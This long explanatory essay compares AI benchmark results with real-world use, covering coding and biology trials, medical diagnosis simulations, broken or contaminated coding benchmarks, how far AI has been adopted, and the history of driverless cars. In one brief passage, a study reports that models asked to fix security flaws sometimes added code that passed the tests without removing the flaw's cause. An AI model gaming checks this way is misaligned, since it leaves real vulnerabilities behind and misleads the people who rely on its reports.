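The 95% confidence interval for the measured effect was 2% to 39% more time. The raw difference was larger, at 34%, but the tasks assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder, and Becker and colleagues corrected for that.

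Screen recordings showed that the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up when they could use AI, but they spent more than the time saved on writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to contribute, and much of what they knew was not written down where the AI could read it.

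Becker and colleagues warned against generalizing to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may help much more. Inexperience with the tools might also explain the slowdown. Domenic Denicola, one of the 16 programmers in the trial, works on Google's Chrome browser. Company policy ruled out most of the best AI coding tools there, so he had used them only on weekend projects. But programmers who already knew Cursor, the main tool in the trial, slowed down by a similar amount.

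The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, more than 800 tasks, and 57 programmers, including ten from the first trial. According to METR (2026), tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero effect.

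The true effect was probably larger, because AI had become too popular for the design to work well. Some programmers refused to join because they did not want to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had chosen not to submit some tasks for the same reason, and one said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to decline. Some participants worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so their reported times were hard to interpret.

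METR therefore calls the new trial very weak evidence about how much the speed-up had grown. Surveys avoid the problem of refusals but depend on people's impressions, which were wrong in the first trial. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

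Faster programmers do not necessarily make a company faster, because colleagues have to review their code. The review article *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes data that the analytics firm Faros AI collected on 22,000 developers. Individual output had risen, but review time, bugs per developer and failures per code change had all grown several times faster. The data don't come from an experiment, and large percentage increases from a small base may not outweigh the gains. But they suggest that a trial that times individual programmers can miss some of the added review work and defects.

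### Novices in a laboratory

By 2025, language models were outscoring experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge, and governments worried that the models might help amateurs make dangerous viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the models helped beginners do hands-on laboratory work.

In one study, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the rest had the internet but no AI. Nobody taught either group the methods. The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

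Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and superforecasters had expected 27% and 12%. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. Even this difference could be due to chance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how healthy cells look and how to handle them.

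The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Their best estimate from all the tasks combined is that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge effect but not against a moderate one.

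Another experiment, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. The participants and problems differed from those in the laboratory trial, but the contrast suggests that much of AI's help on computer problems does not carry over to laboratory work. This was partly because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and novices could not spot the errors, though an expert might have.

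### Simulated patients

Microsoft's study in Science, which Microsoft AI described in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), was closer to a doctor's work than a written exam is. Microsoft's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases step by step, asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis.

| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
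|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians could consult reference materials. In an earlier version of the study, from 2025, they could not, and they averaged about 20% on cases from the same journal. Fairer conditions seem to have narrowed the gap, but it was still very large. Generalists would also normally refer a patient with a baffling illness to a specialist, so the physicians' 36% understates what a hospital would achieve.

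In a simulation, someone has already turned the patient's illness into written findings, and a request for information brings a clear reply. Real patients forget things, describe pain vaguely or hide how much they drink, and a doctor may notice something in the room that nobody wrote down. The doctor also has to persuade the patient to accept treatment, then follow up if it doesn't work.

Unlike patients in a waiting room, the journal's cases also all have a diagnosis worth publishing. Suppose that ten of every 1,000 patients have a certain serious disease, and that a system catches nine of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. That adds about 50 false alarms, so only nine of the 59 patients it flags will have the disease. A test made up entirely of sick people can't measure how often a system raises such false alarms. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, and MAI-DxO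 still led on them by 33 percentage points. That is strong evidence that AI can help with diagnosis, but only a trial with real patients could show whether they end up healthier.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

The studies so far compare good tests with more realistic work, but a test can also become a worse measure over time, as SWE-bench Verified did. OpenAI released this benchmark in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an earlier one. It gives a model a real problem report from an open-source project, then runs hidden tests on the model's fix. Developers soon began reporting their scores on it with each model release, and for a while it measured progress well.

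OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) recommended abandoning the benchmark. One of its two reasons was that the problems and their solutions were public, so models had seen some of them in training. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. The Decoder also noted that OpenAI might have a strategic interest in retiring a test that made its rivals look good.

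The second reason was that many of the hidden tests OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions. Some accepted only one way of fixing the problem, requiring, for example, a function name that the report never mentioned. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for. Memorized answers raise a model's score and faulty tests lower it, so the result can look plausible even when it measures the model's ability poorly. As the best models approach the top of the scale, these errors can easily be larger than the real differences between them.

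OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but in July its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were also broken. If correct work failed on all of those tasks, a perfect programmer would score only about 70%. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that anyone who publishes a ranking also publish checks for leaked answers and hidden requirements, plus a second score on the problems that pass those checks.

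### Would a maintainer merge it?

Correct code is not always good enough to use. In preliminary work alongside its first trial, METR found that an AI agent could often get the main functionality of a programmer's task right but left out tests or documentation, or broke the project's style rules. A benchmark that checked only the main functionality would have counted these attempts as successes.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tests whether a project's maintainers would accept an AI's code change into the project. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks and grading criteria for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A change that fails any essential requirement scores zero. Otherwise it earns points for qualities such as readability.

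One task asked for a new function to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, so the change would have passed an ordinary test. But if a programmer later changed the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line of each long warning would go there. The maintainers counted this as a reason to reject the change.

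When FrontierCode came out in June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score, with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a version with larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, and in November Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. Since an acceptable change can lose points for style, the share of acceptable changes is at least as high as the score. If acceptable changes earned 90% of the points on average, a score of 49.1% would mean about 55% of changes were acceptable.

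These figures still don't show how AI compares with people, because Cognition gives no score for human programmers. Maintainers often ask human contributors for changes before accepting their work, while FrontierCode scores a single submission. Cognition also sells an AI programmer, Devin, so it has an interest in how buyers judge coding tools, though its own model, SWE-2, scored only 23.9% on the new version.

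Two other studies from 2026 looked at work that is harder to learn from public code or to check with a test. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* used private code from real companies for work such as billing and taxes. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts, but the study had only ten tasks. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two models to fix six serious security flaws. The models often blocked only some of the routes an attacker could use, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause of the flaw.

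### Is the gap shrinking?

Most of these results come from models that developers have since replaced.

| Study | AI tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | Tasks took 19% longer |
| Hong and colleagues | Leading models of mid-2025 | No clear gain in completing the core tasks |
| METR's second trial | Tools of late 2025 | Tasks took 4% to 18% less time |
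| Mierczuk and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Few complete security repairs |
| Specific Labs | Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 38.8% of attempts succeeded |
| Cognition | Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026 | 45.5% on FrontierCode 2.0 |

In software, the gap between test scores and real work has shrunk for any fixed kind of task. The two METR trials suggest this, although their confidence intervals overlap slightly. The best score on FrontierCode rose from 34.3% in June to 54.6% in October, though the October score is from a revised version, 1.1, that may not be exactly comparable. A forecast for 2026 based on the slowdown of early 2025 would probably have been wrong within a year.

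But the gap reappears when people give the models harder work. Opus 5.5's score fell by nine points between FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0, and Grok 4.7's fell by 19, from 47.6% to 28.6%. According to Cognition, models have become very good at following detailed instructions but still struggle to infer what a user wants, follow unstated rules and foresee the long-term effects of a change. Most test questions are written so that models don't need these skills, which employees use all day.

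Biology and medicine provide much less evidence about the trend. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their trial as a worst-case estimate for newer models, which make fewer errors with DNA sequences, or for people with more practice using AI. Better models would remove some of the obstacles the trial's novices met, but they would help less with sterile technique and steady pipetting, which beginners must learn through hands-on practice.

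## How fast has AI software spread?

Even a capable AI model changes nothing in a workplace until people there start using it. Brooks's seventh warning was about this delay, and in 2017 he illustrated it with old machines still in use. The US Air Force introduced the B-52H bomber in 1961 and planned to fly it until at least 2040. Brooks had seen factory PCs that still ran Windows 3.0, released in 1990, because they still did their one job. Even new factories relied on programmable logic controllers, a type of industrial computer that dates from 1968. Technicians still program these controllers as though they were the 24-volt relays they replaced. One major manufacturer told Brooks it aimed for three software upgrades every 20 years.

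These examples all involve hardware, or software tied to it. In the same essay for MIT Technology Review, Brooks noted that Facebook released new features almost hourly and could easily withdraw a faulty one. A reader in 2017 could have concluded that the warning did not cover a chatbot on a website, although Brooks applied it to "almost all innovations in robotics and AI".

### Brooks's four time scales

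In August 2026 Brooks made clear that the warning does cover software. He separated four processes that people tend to confuse.

| Process | How long it takes, according to Brooks |
|---|---|
| Turning a research idea into a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer |
| Hype | Often under a year |
| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware |
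| Reshaping the economy | More than 50 years of continuous use at scale |

The first mathematical models of neurons date from 1943, and the version that today's neural networks still resemble became standard in 1960. Current language models took about sixty more years of research. Hype about AI agents spread within months. Brooks saw no advertisements for them on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, but a year later they were on most buses that carried AI advertising. His examples of technologies that reshaped the economy include household electricity and container shipping.

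His example of software deployment is the operating system Unix. Bell Labs began developing it in 1969, and companies were selling versions of it 15 years later, but Microsoft Windows became dominant. Linux, a free version of Unix, followed in 1991. Within five years every computer science graduate student had heard of it, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. Most servers and billions of mobile devices now run Linux.

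The example makes software seem to spread more slowly than it usually does. Microsoft sold the main competing system, so it had more reason than anyone to hold out. An operating system is also unusually hard to replace because all the other programs on a computer depend on it, whereas people can try a chatbot without giving anything up. *Deployment at scale takes decades*, an earlier post by Brooks, counts 40 years from a 1985 paper on how robots make maps to the method's wide use. But researchers needed about 30 of those years to make the method practical, so most of that time counts as research under his later scheme.

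A reader of the 2026 post suggested that generative AI might shorten the process to ten years. Brooks answered that this was the "this time is different" mistake, and that there was no reason to assume it. But his own post contains a possible reason, because he wrote that software can spread to thousands of machines without much of a supply chain "if the machines already exist", and for AI the machines did exist. Brooks still expected the process to take 20 years because some businesses wait to see how others fare, and some people don't want to change how they work.

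OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so a 20-year period starting then would end in 2042. It is too early to judge the forecast, but four years of data show how far AI has spread by several measures.

### The number of users

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the company's total at 1.2 billion in September 2026, or about one in seven people. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier (PPC Land, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*). The two totals can't be added because the Gemini figure includes people who opened the app only once in a month, and many people use both products.

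*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) uses surveys to compare the spread of generative AI with that of personal computers and the internet, measuring each from its first mass-market product. The Harvard Crimson reported the paper's finding that 39.4% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI about two years after ChatGPT's launch (Delcid, Gao and Jeon, 2024). The internet had reached about 20% after two years, and personal computers about 20% after three. At work alone, generative AI had spread about as fast as the PC.

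A faster start is not surprising, because a PC cost thousands of dollars in the 1980s and ChatGPT's basic version is free. But adoption has continued to grow. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that 62% of working-age adults used generative AI in May 2026, and 45% of workers used it for their jobs. Brooks's 20 years would have been a badly wrong forecast for the number of users.

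### Spending

Paying for AI is stronger evidence of adoption than trying a free version. The leading companies' annualized revenue reached $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone passed $100 billion by July 2026, sooner than forecasters expected. Revenue has grown very fast, but $100 billion is still less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output.

Each month, Ramp, a company that sells corporate payment cards, measures the share of its business customers that pay for an AI product. That share had passed half by September 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). It was highest in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, and lowest in hotels and restaurants. Ramp's customers aren't a random sample of American businesses, so its figure may be too high for the country as a whole. It also leaves out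 free tools and AI features built into other software, which could make it too low.

Revenue can also grow because existing customers buy more, without AI reaching anyone new. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the top 10% of firms by AI usage generate 8.3 times as much output per user as typical firms, and that the gap is widening. Revenue therefore shows how much AI is worth to customers, but doesn't reliably show how many workplaces have changed.

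### How many firms use AI?

Survey estimates of the share of firms using AI range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten, depending on whom the survey asks and what it counts. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares several of them. The highest comes from the consulting firm McKinsey, and more than a third of its respondents work for organizations with over $1 billion in revenue. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The US Census Bureau surveys American businesses of all sizes every two weeks, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the results.

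| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, in Benaich | Respondents whose organization regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms actively using AI | 69% |
| Ramp, in Benaich | Ramp's business customers that paid for AI in September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Census Bureau, in Kent Applied | Businesses that used AI in any function in the two weeks to October 4, 2026 | 24.6% |

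The Census figure gives every business equal weight, and most American businesses have only a few employees. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reports that the share was 40.7% among businesses with at least 250 employees.

The wording of a survey question can change the measured rate of AI adoption more than a year of growth does. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms only about AI used in "producing goods or services", so a factory where only the marketing staff used ChatGPT to write would not count. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* notes that in Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for any business purpose as use it in production.

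Results from the older question also seemed to support the skeptics. In November 2025, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used the Census survey to estimate that the share of Americans using AI at work had recently fallen by a percentage point to 11%, and called demand for the technology "surprisingly flimsy". But *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) found that the share of firms using AI had grown by 68% in the year to September 2025, so the fall was at most a brief dip after a steep rise.

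On the broader question, about use in "any of its business functions", 17.3% of businesses reported using AI in November 2025 and 24.6% in October 2026. An executive order then required the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name does not seem to have confused many respondents. At the pace of November 2025 to October 2026, half of all businesses would be using AI by late 2029, seven years after ChatGPT appeared.

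Firms have predicted their own adoption well. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025 and that their plans implied 22% within six months. By July the share was between 21% and 22%. A Federal Reserve (2026) note found that firms' plans for the first half of 2025 were also about right. Asking firms what they intend to do is a better way to forecast the next six months than relying on a company's promise or a general rule that software takes decades to spread.

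But a firm that uses AI may use it very little. Among the adopters in the Census paper, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

### How much of people's work involves AI?

The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the best available measure of depth of adoption, using Bick, Blandin and Deming's quarterly survey.

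| Measure | Late 2024 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of all work hours in which people used it | 4.1% | 6.3% |

Dividing the second row by the first gives the share of work hours a typical user spends using AI. It rose slightly, from about 15% to 16%, or roughly six hours of a 40-hour week. So most of the growth in hours came from new users rather than heavier use by existing ones. Bick and colleagues also found that the average user's weekly hours at work had stayed flat.

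These averages can hide a minority who use AI constantly. In a Gallup poll of 23,717 workers in February 2026, half used AI at work and 13% used it daily (Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026)).

Since August 2025, Bick and colleagues have also used the survey to ask about particular tasks. They show workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation, taken from a government database. Workers mark the tasks that are part of their job, then those that AI regularly helps with. Among people who read documents to gather technical information, 61% use AI for it. For driving trucks or collecting samples from patients, the figure is zero.

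Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use AI. But no task in the survey has an adoption rate above 70%, and fewer than 3% of tasks exceed 50%. Their published distribution implies an average adoption rate of about 20%, so workers regularly use AI for roughly one in five of the tasks they said they do. That is much higher than the 6.3% of hours in which they use AI, presumably because they use it for only part of the time a task takes.

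AI's capabilities only partly predict where people use it. Researchers have rated occupations by "exposure", meaning how much of the work AI could affect. These ratings explain between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption, depending on the rating. Office and administrative workers tend to use AI less than their exposure would suggest, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. For example, fewer than 8% of receptionists and information clerks use it at work, compared with 79% of software developers.

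The survey relies on what people notice and remember, so it misses AI that runs unseen inside other software. Bick and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower bound. The survey also counts hours of human use, so it would miss an agent that works overnight without supervision. If more work shifts to such agents, the share of hours people spend using AI will understate how much AI does.

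### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the fullest argument for slow adoption in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They don't expect AI's abilities to hit a wall. They argue that its effects will be gradual even if the abilities keep improving quickly, because four things have to happen in turn, each at its own speed. The slides for Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* give an example of each:

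1. Researchers develop a method, such as the language model.
2. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in.
3. Early adopters learn to use it, for instance to make simple apps of their own.
4. People and institutions adapt to it, which could eventually mean software tailored to each person.

The last stage can require new laws, new job descriptions or agreement among many organizations. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernizing it are obvious.

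Electric motors went on sale in the 1880s, but factories did not use them widely until the 1920s, Timothy Lee writes in the newsletter Understanding AI, drawing on a 1990 paper by the economist Paul David. A steam-powered factory drove all its machines from one shaft. The main benefits of electricity came from giving each workstation its own motor, which required designing a new kind of factory and training people to build it.

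Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, when a company makes an ability available to users, from diffusion, when people change what they do because of it. Counts of users mostly reflect deployment. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. A majority of American doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but those uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12% used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier.

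They also criticize a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months. The chart compares ChatGPT with services such as Instagram, which is of little use until a user's friends join, and Netflix, which required a subscription. It also stops before growth slowed. By their account, ChatGPT took about another year to reach 200 million users.

The skeptics were right that two months of use out of curiosity proved little. But the number of users has grown about sixfold since then, so the slowdown did not last. Reasoning models are also a mixed example. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, and ChatGPT began deciding automatically when to use a reasoning model, which Narayanan and Kapoor say dramatically increased the use of these models. One company's design change removed much of a lag that had seemed to come from people being slow to change their habits.

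### The case for faster adoption

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor were looking at the most cautious adopters. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay had described a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. To adopt such a tool, a hospital must hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, connect it to its records and train its staff. But a doctor who wants ChatGPT's opinion on a treatment plan only has to type in the plan. One study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

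Earlier technologies lacked this shortcut. To get online in the 1990s, a family had to buy a PC and pay for a slow connection, and there were few websites to visit. By 2022 billions of people owned a phone or computer with a browser, and cloud companies had data centers that could run the models. A new model can reach all its users on the day it is released. Many of those phones and servers run Linux, so the deployment that Brooks cited as slow helped AI software spread quickly.

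The Census data support the claim that AI can bypass institutions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that employees used AI for work tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms reported using it in a business function, so workers in some firms adopted AI before their employer did.

The evidence about doctors is harder to interpret because the 76% and the 12% come from different surveys with different questions. A doctor who has once asked ChatGPT about a case might count in the first but not in the second. The AI Futures Project also cites a study in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Among all American workers, it rose by about 12 percentage points in almost two years, from 33.3% to 45.2%, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026). Lawyers may be unusually keen to use AI, but some of the increase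 reported for them probably reflects differences in who answered or what counted as use.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's instant availability is new. They think it has made diffusion only slightly faster, and that it feels much faster because people now have to decide about each new use of AI as soon as they hear of it. The worker survey supports them on this point, since the typical user's hours hardly changed. Management also seems to matter. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that adoption in Europe and the United States is closely linked to whether firms encourage it.

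### What each side expects next

Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative economic and social effects to take decades. When asked about 2027, they said the world would be "pretty much like the world in 2025". They decline to describe 2035, because they think too much depends on political and institutional choices. This makes their view hard to score. Even the 2027 prediction is hard to judge, because a software developer might already say that 2026 looks nothing like 2025, while a nurse might see little difference.

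The AI Futures Project predicted in 2025 that AI would begin improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems would be able to overcome most other obstacles. Its scenario depends most on adoption by the AI companies themselves, followed by governments and armed forces, and does not require restaurants or hospitals to adopt AI quickly. AI companies have few regulators to satisfy and know the technology better than anyone, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is already speeding up research there. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if such a loop begins.

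Lee's view is between the two. He expects individual firms to need years to adapt, and the whole economy perhaps decades. Skeptics often cite a 2025 study by an MIT group, which found that 95% of companies' AI pilot projects achieved little or nothing. Lee points out that this figure applied to custom-built tools, and that pilots based on general-purpose models such as ChatGPT led to successful use 40% of the time.

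### Where the warning fits

Brooks's warning was a poor guide to the number of users and to revenue, which both grew too quickly for a 20-year rule to be useful. His 2017 examples were also the wrong kind of product to compare with chatbots, because people can start using a chatbot without waiting for a factory to replace its equipment.

Brooks's rule fits the depth of use much better. After nearly four years, people were using generative AI in about 6% of American work hours, and most firms that had adopted it used it for only a few purposes. The remaining obstacles are largely the ones Brooks named: firms that wait for others to go first and people who keep working as before.

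Whether 20 years is the right figure depends on how the growth continues. If the share of work hours keeps growing by the same percentage each year as it has since 2024, it will reach half in about 2034. If it keeps adding the same number of percentage points each year, it won't reach half until after 2055. Brooks's date of 2042 falls between the two.

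## Why have driverless cars and robots taken so long?

A company has to build a driverless car and show that it is safe before anyone can ride in it, so Brooks's warning about slow deployment should fit cars and robots better than chatbots. Many company leaders expected no such delay. Between 2015 and 2019, they gave dates for the arrival of driverless cars, often robotaxis, which carry passengers without a human driver.

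| Who and when | Promise | What existed at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, head of Google's car project, March 2015 | His 11-year-old son would not need a driving license in four and a half years | A small Waymo service near Phoenix, mostly with an employee at the wheel |
| BMW, July 2016 | Fully automated cars in production by 2021 | A new electric model with driver assistance |
| Ford, August 2016 | Robotaxis without steering wheels, in large numbers, by 2021 | Test cars from Ford's partner Argo AI, with a human at the wheel |
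| Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Human drivers on nearly all rides; Lyft had sold its self-driving division |
| Tesla, October 2016 | A car drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such drive |
| General Motors (GM), November 2017 | Robotaxis in big cities in 2019 | Test cars; GM's subsidiary Cruise had postponed its launch |
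| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguar robotaxis by about 2022, enough for a million trips a day | Hundreds of cars |
| Tesla, April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | Trial software for selected owners, who had to be ready to take over |

None of these came true on time. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) contains a longer list of 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen of them had deadlines up to 2025, and by Brooks's count none has come true, even late. This is partly because his strict definition of a driverless car excludes cars that remote staff sometimes help.

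Driverless services opened a few years later than promised. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, and Cruise did so in San Francisco in 2022, three years after GM's date. The companies missed their promises about scale by much more. Waymo gave a little over 70,000 rides a day in November 2026, about 7% of the million a day it had talked about for 2022.

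The experts' forecasts needed less correction than the companies' did. The researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2016 expected machines to be able to drive trucks by 2027. In spring 2025, Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver, though it soon put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request. Adding years to the experts' forecast would probably not have made it more accurate.

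### From the first drives to a taxi service

In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his team at the Bundeswehr University Munich had a van drive itself along a freeway for 20 kilometers at about 90 kilometers an hour. In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States with a computer doing 98% of the steering and researchers working the pedals.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, then held three races. In the first, in 2004, no vehicle got further than eight miles along a 142-mile desert course, but five finished a similar course the next year. In the 2007 race, cars had to drive about 60 miles on the streets of a disused air base in California, obeying traffic rules among other moving cars. Six of the eleven finalists finished. Google hired several engineers from the races in 2009 to start the project that became Waymo. In 2015 one of its cars took a blind man, Steve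 Mahan, through Austin with nobody else on board.

A successful demonstration is weak evidence that a car is safe, though by then it was easy to think that driverless cars were nearly ready. Figures from Waymo imply that human drivers on the streets it serves have a crash that injures someone about once every 260,000 miles. A car that had such crashes a thousand times as often would still average 260 miles between them, so it would probably have completed both the Munich drive and the 2007 race.

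Cruise launched a public robotaxi service before it failed. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging. GM closed the robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it.

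### Waymo's growth

In February 2023, Waymo (2023) announced its first million miles with nobody at the wheel. Weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* calculated that at this rate Waymo could reach a million a week by early 2026. In February 2026 the figure was about 400,000, according to Hong (2026) in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. By November it was more than half a million, according to Nusca (2026) in *What California regulators want from Waymo*. Rides had been doubling every five months, but the latest doubling took about a year and a half. Heeding Brooks's warning about exponentials would have improved eWeek's forecast.

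Waymo has expanded faster geographically. It served five American cities at the end of 2025 and 15 by November 2026, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The new cities include Denver, where snow is common. In August, AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reported that Waymo would soon begin mapping and test drives in Munich, 39 years after Dickmanns's van.

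The company doesn't publish the exact size of its fleet (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month*). Brooks cites an estimate of about 1,800 cars in August 2025, and a recall in June 2026 covered nearly 4,000.

Waymo's main rivals in the United States are far behind. Amazon's Zoox runs cars without steering wheels in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. Tesla began a service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in each front passenger seat. In October its chief executive, Elon Musk, said Tesla would have 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year. In November he said the fleet would double, which would make about 60. In mid-2026 Brooks wrote that all of Tesla's robotaxis still had an employee on board or in a car following them. The largest service outside the United States is probably Apollo Go, owned by the Chinese company Baidu, which reported 250,000 driverless rides a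 week in October 2025.

Tesla hopes to turn the driver-assistance software in its customers' cars into a full self-driving system. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo called that route a "false summit" without naming Tesla. Waymo has an interest in saying so, but the argument is reasonable. Driver assistance can be useful even if it makes a dangerous mistake every few hundred miles, because the driver corrects it. A robotaxi with the same software would have no driver to correct it, so it would soon hurt someone.

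### How safe are the cars?

Waymo compares its crash record with an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same places. Over 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. They had about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.8 for human drivers.

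The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that American insurers fund, made a separate comparison over about 50 million miles. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The result was less favorable in Austin, as the headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) indicates. But both comparisons found that Waymo's cars crash much less often than people do on city streets.

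Waymo's data come only from urban roads that it had mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and the human crash rates it uses for comparison cover surface streets but not freeways. The data therefore don't establish how safe the cars are on other roads.

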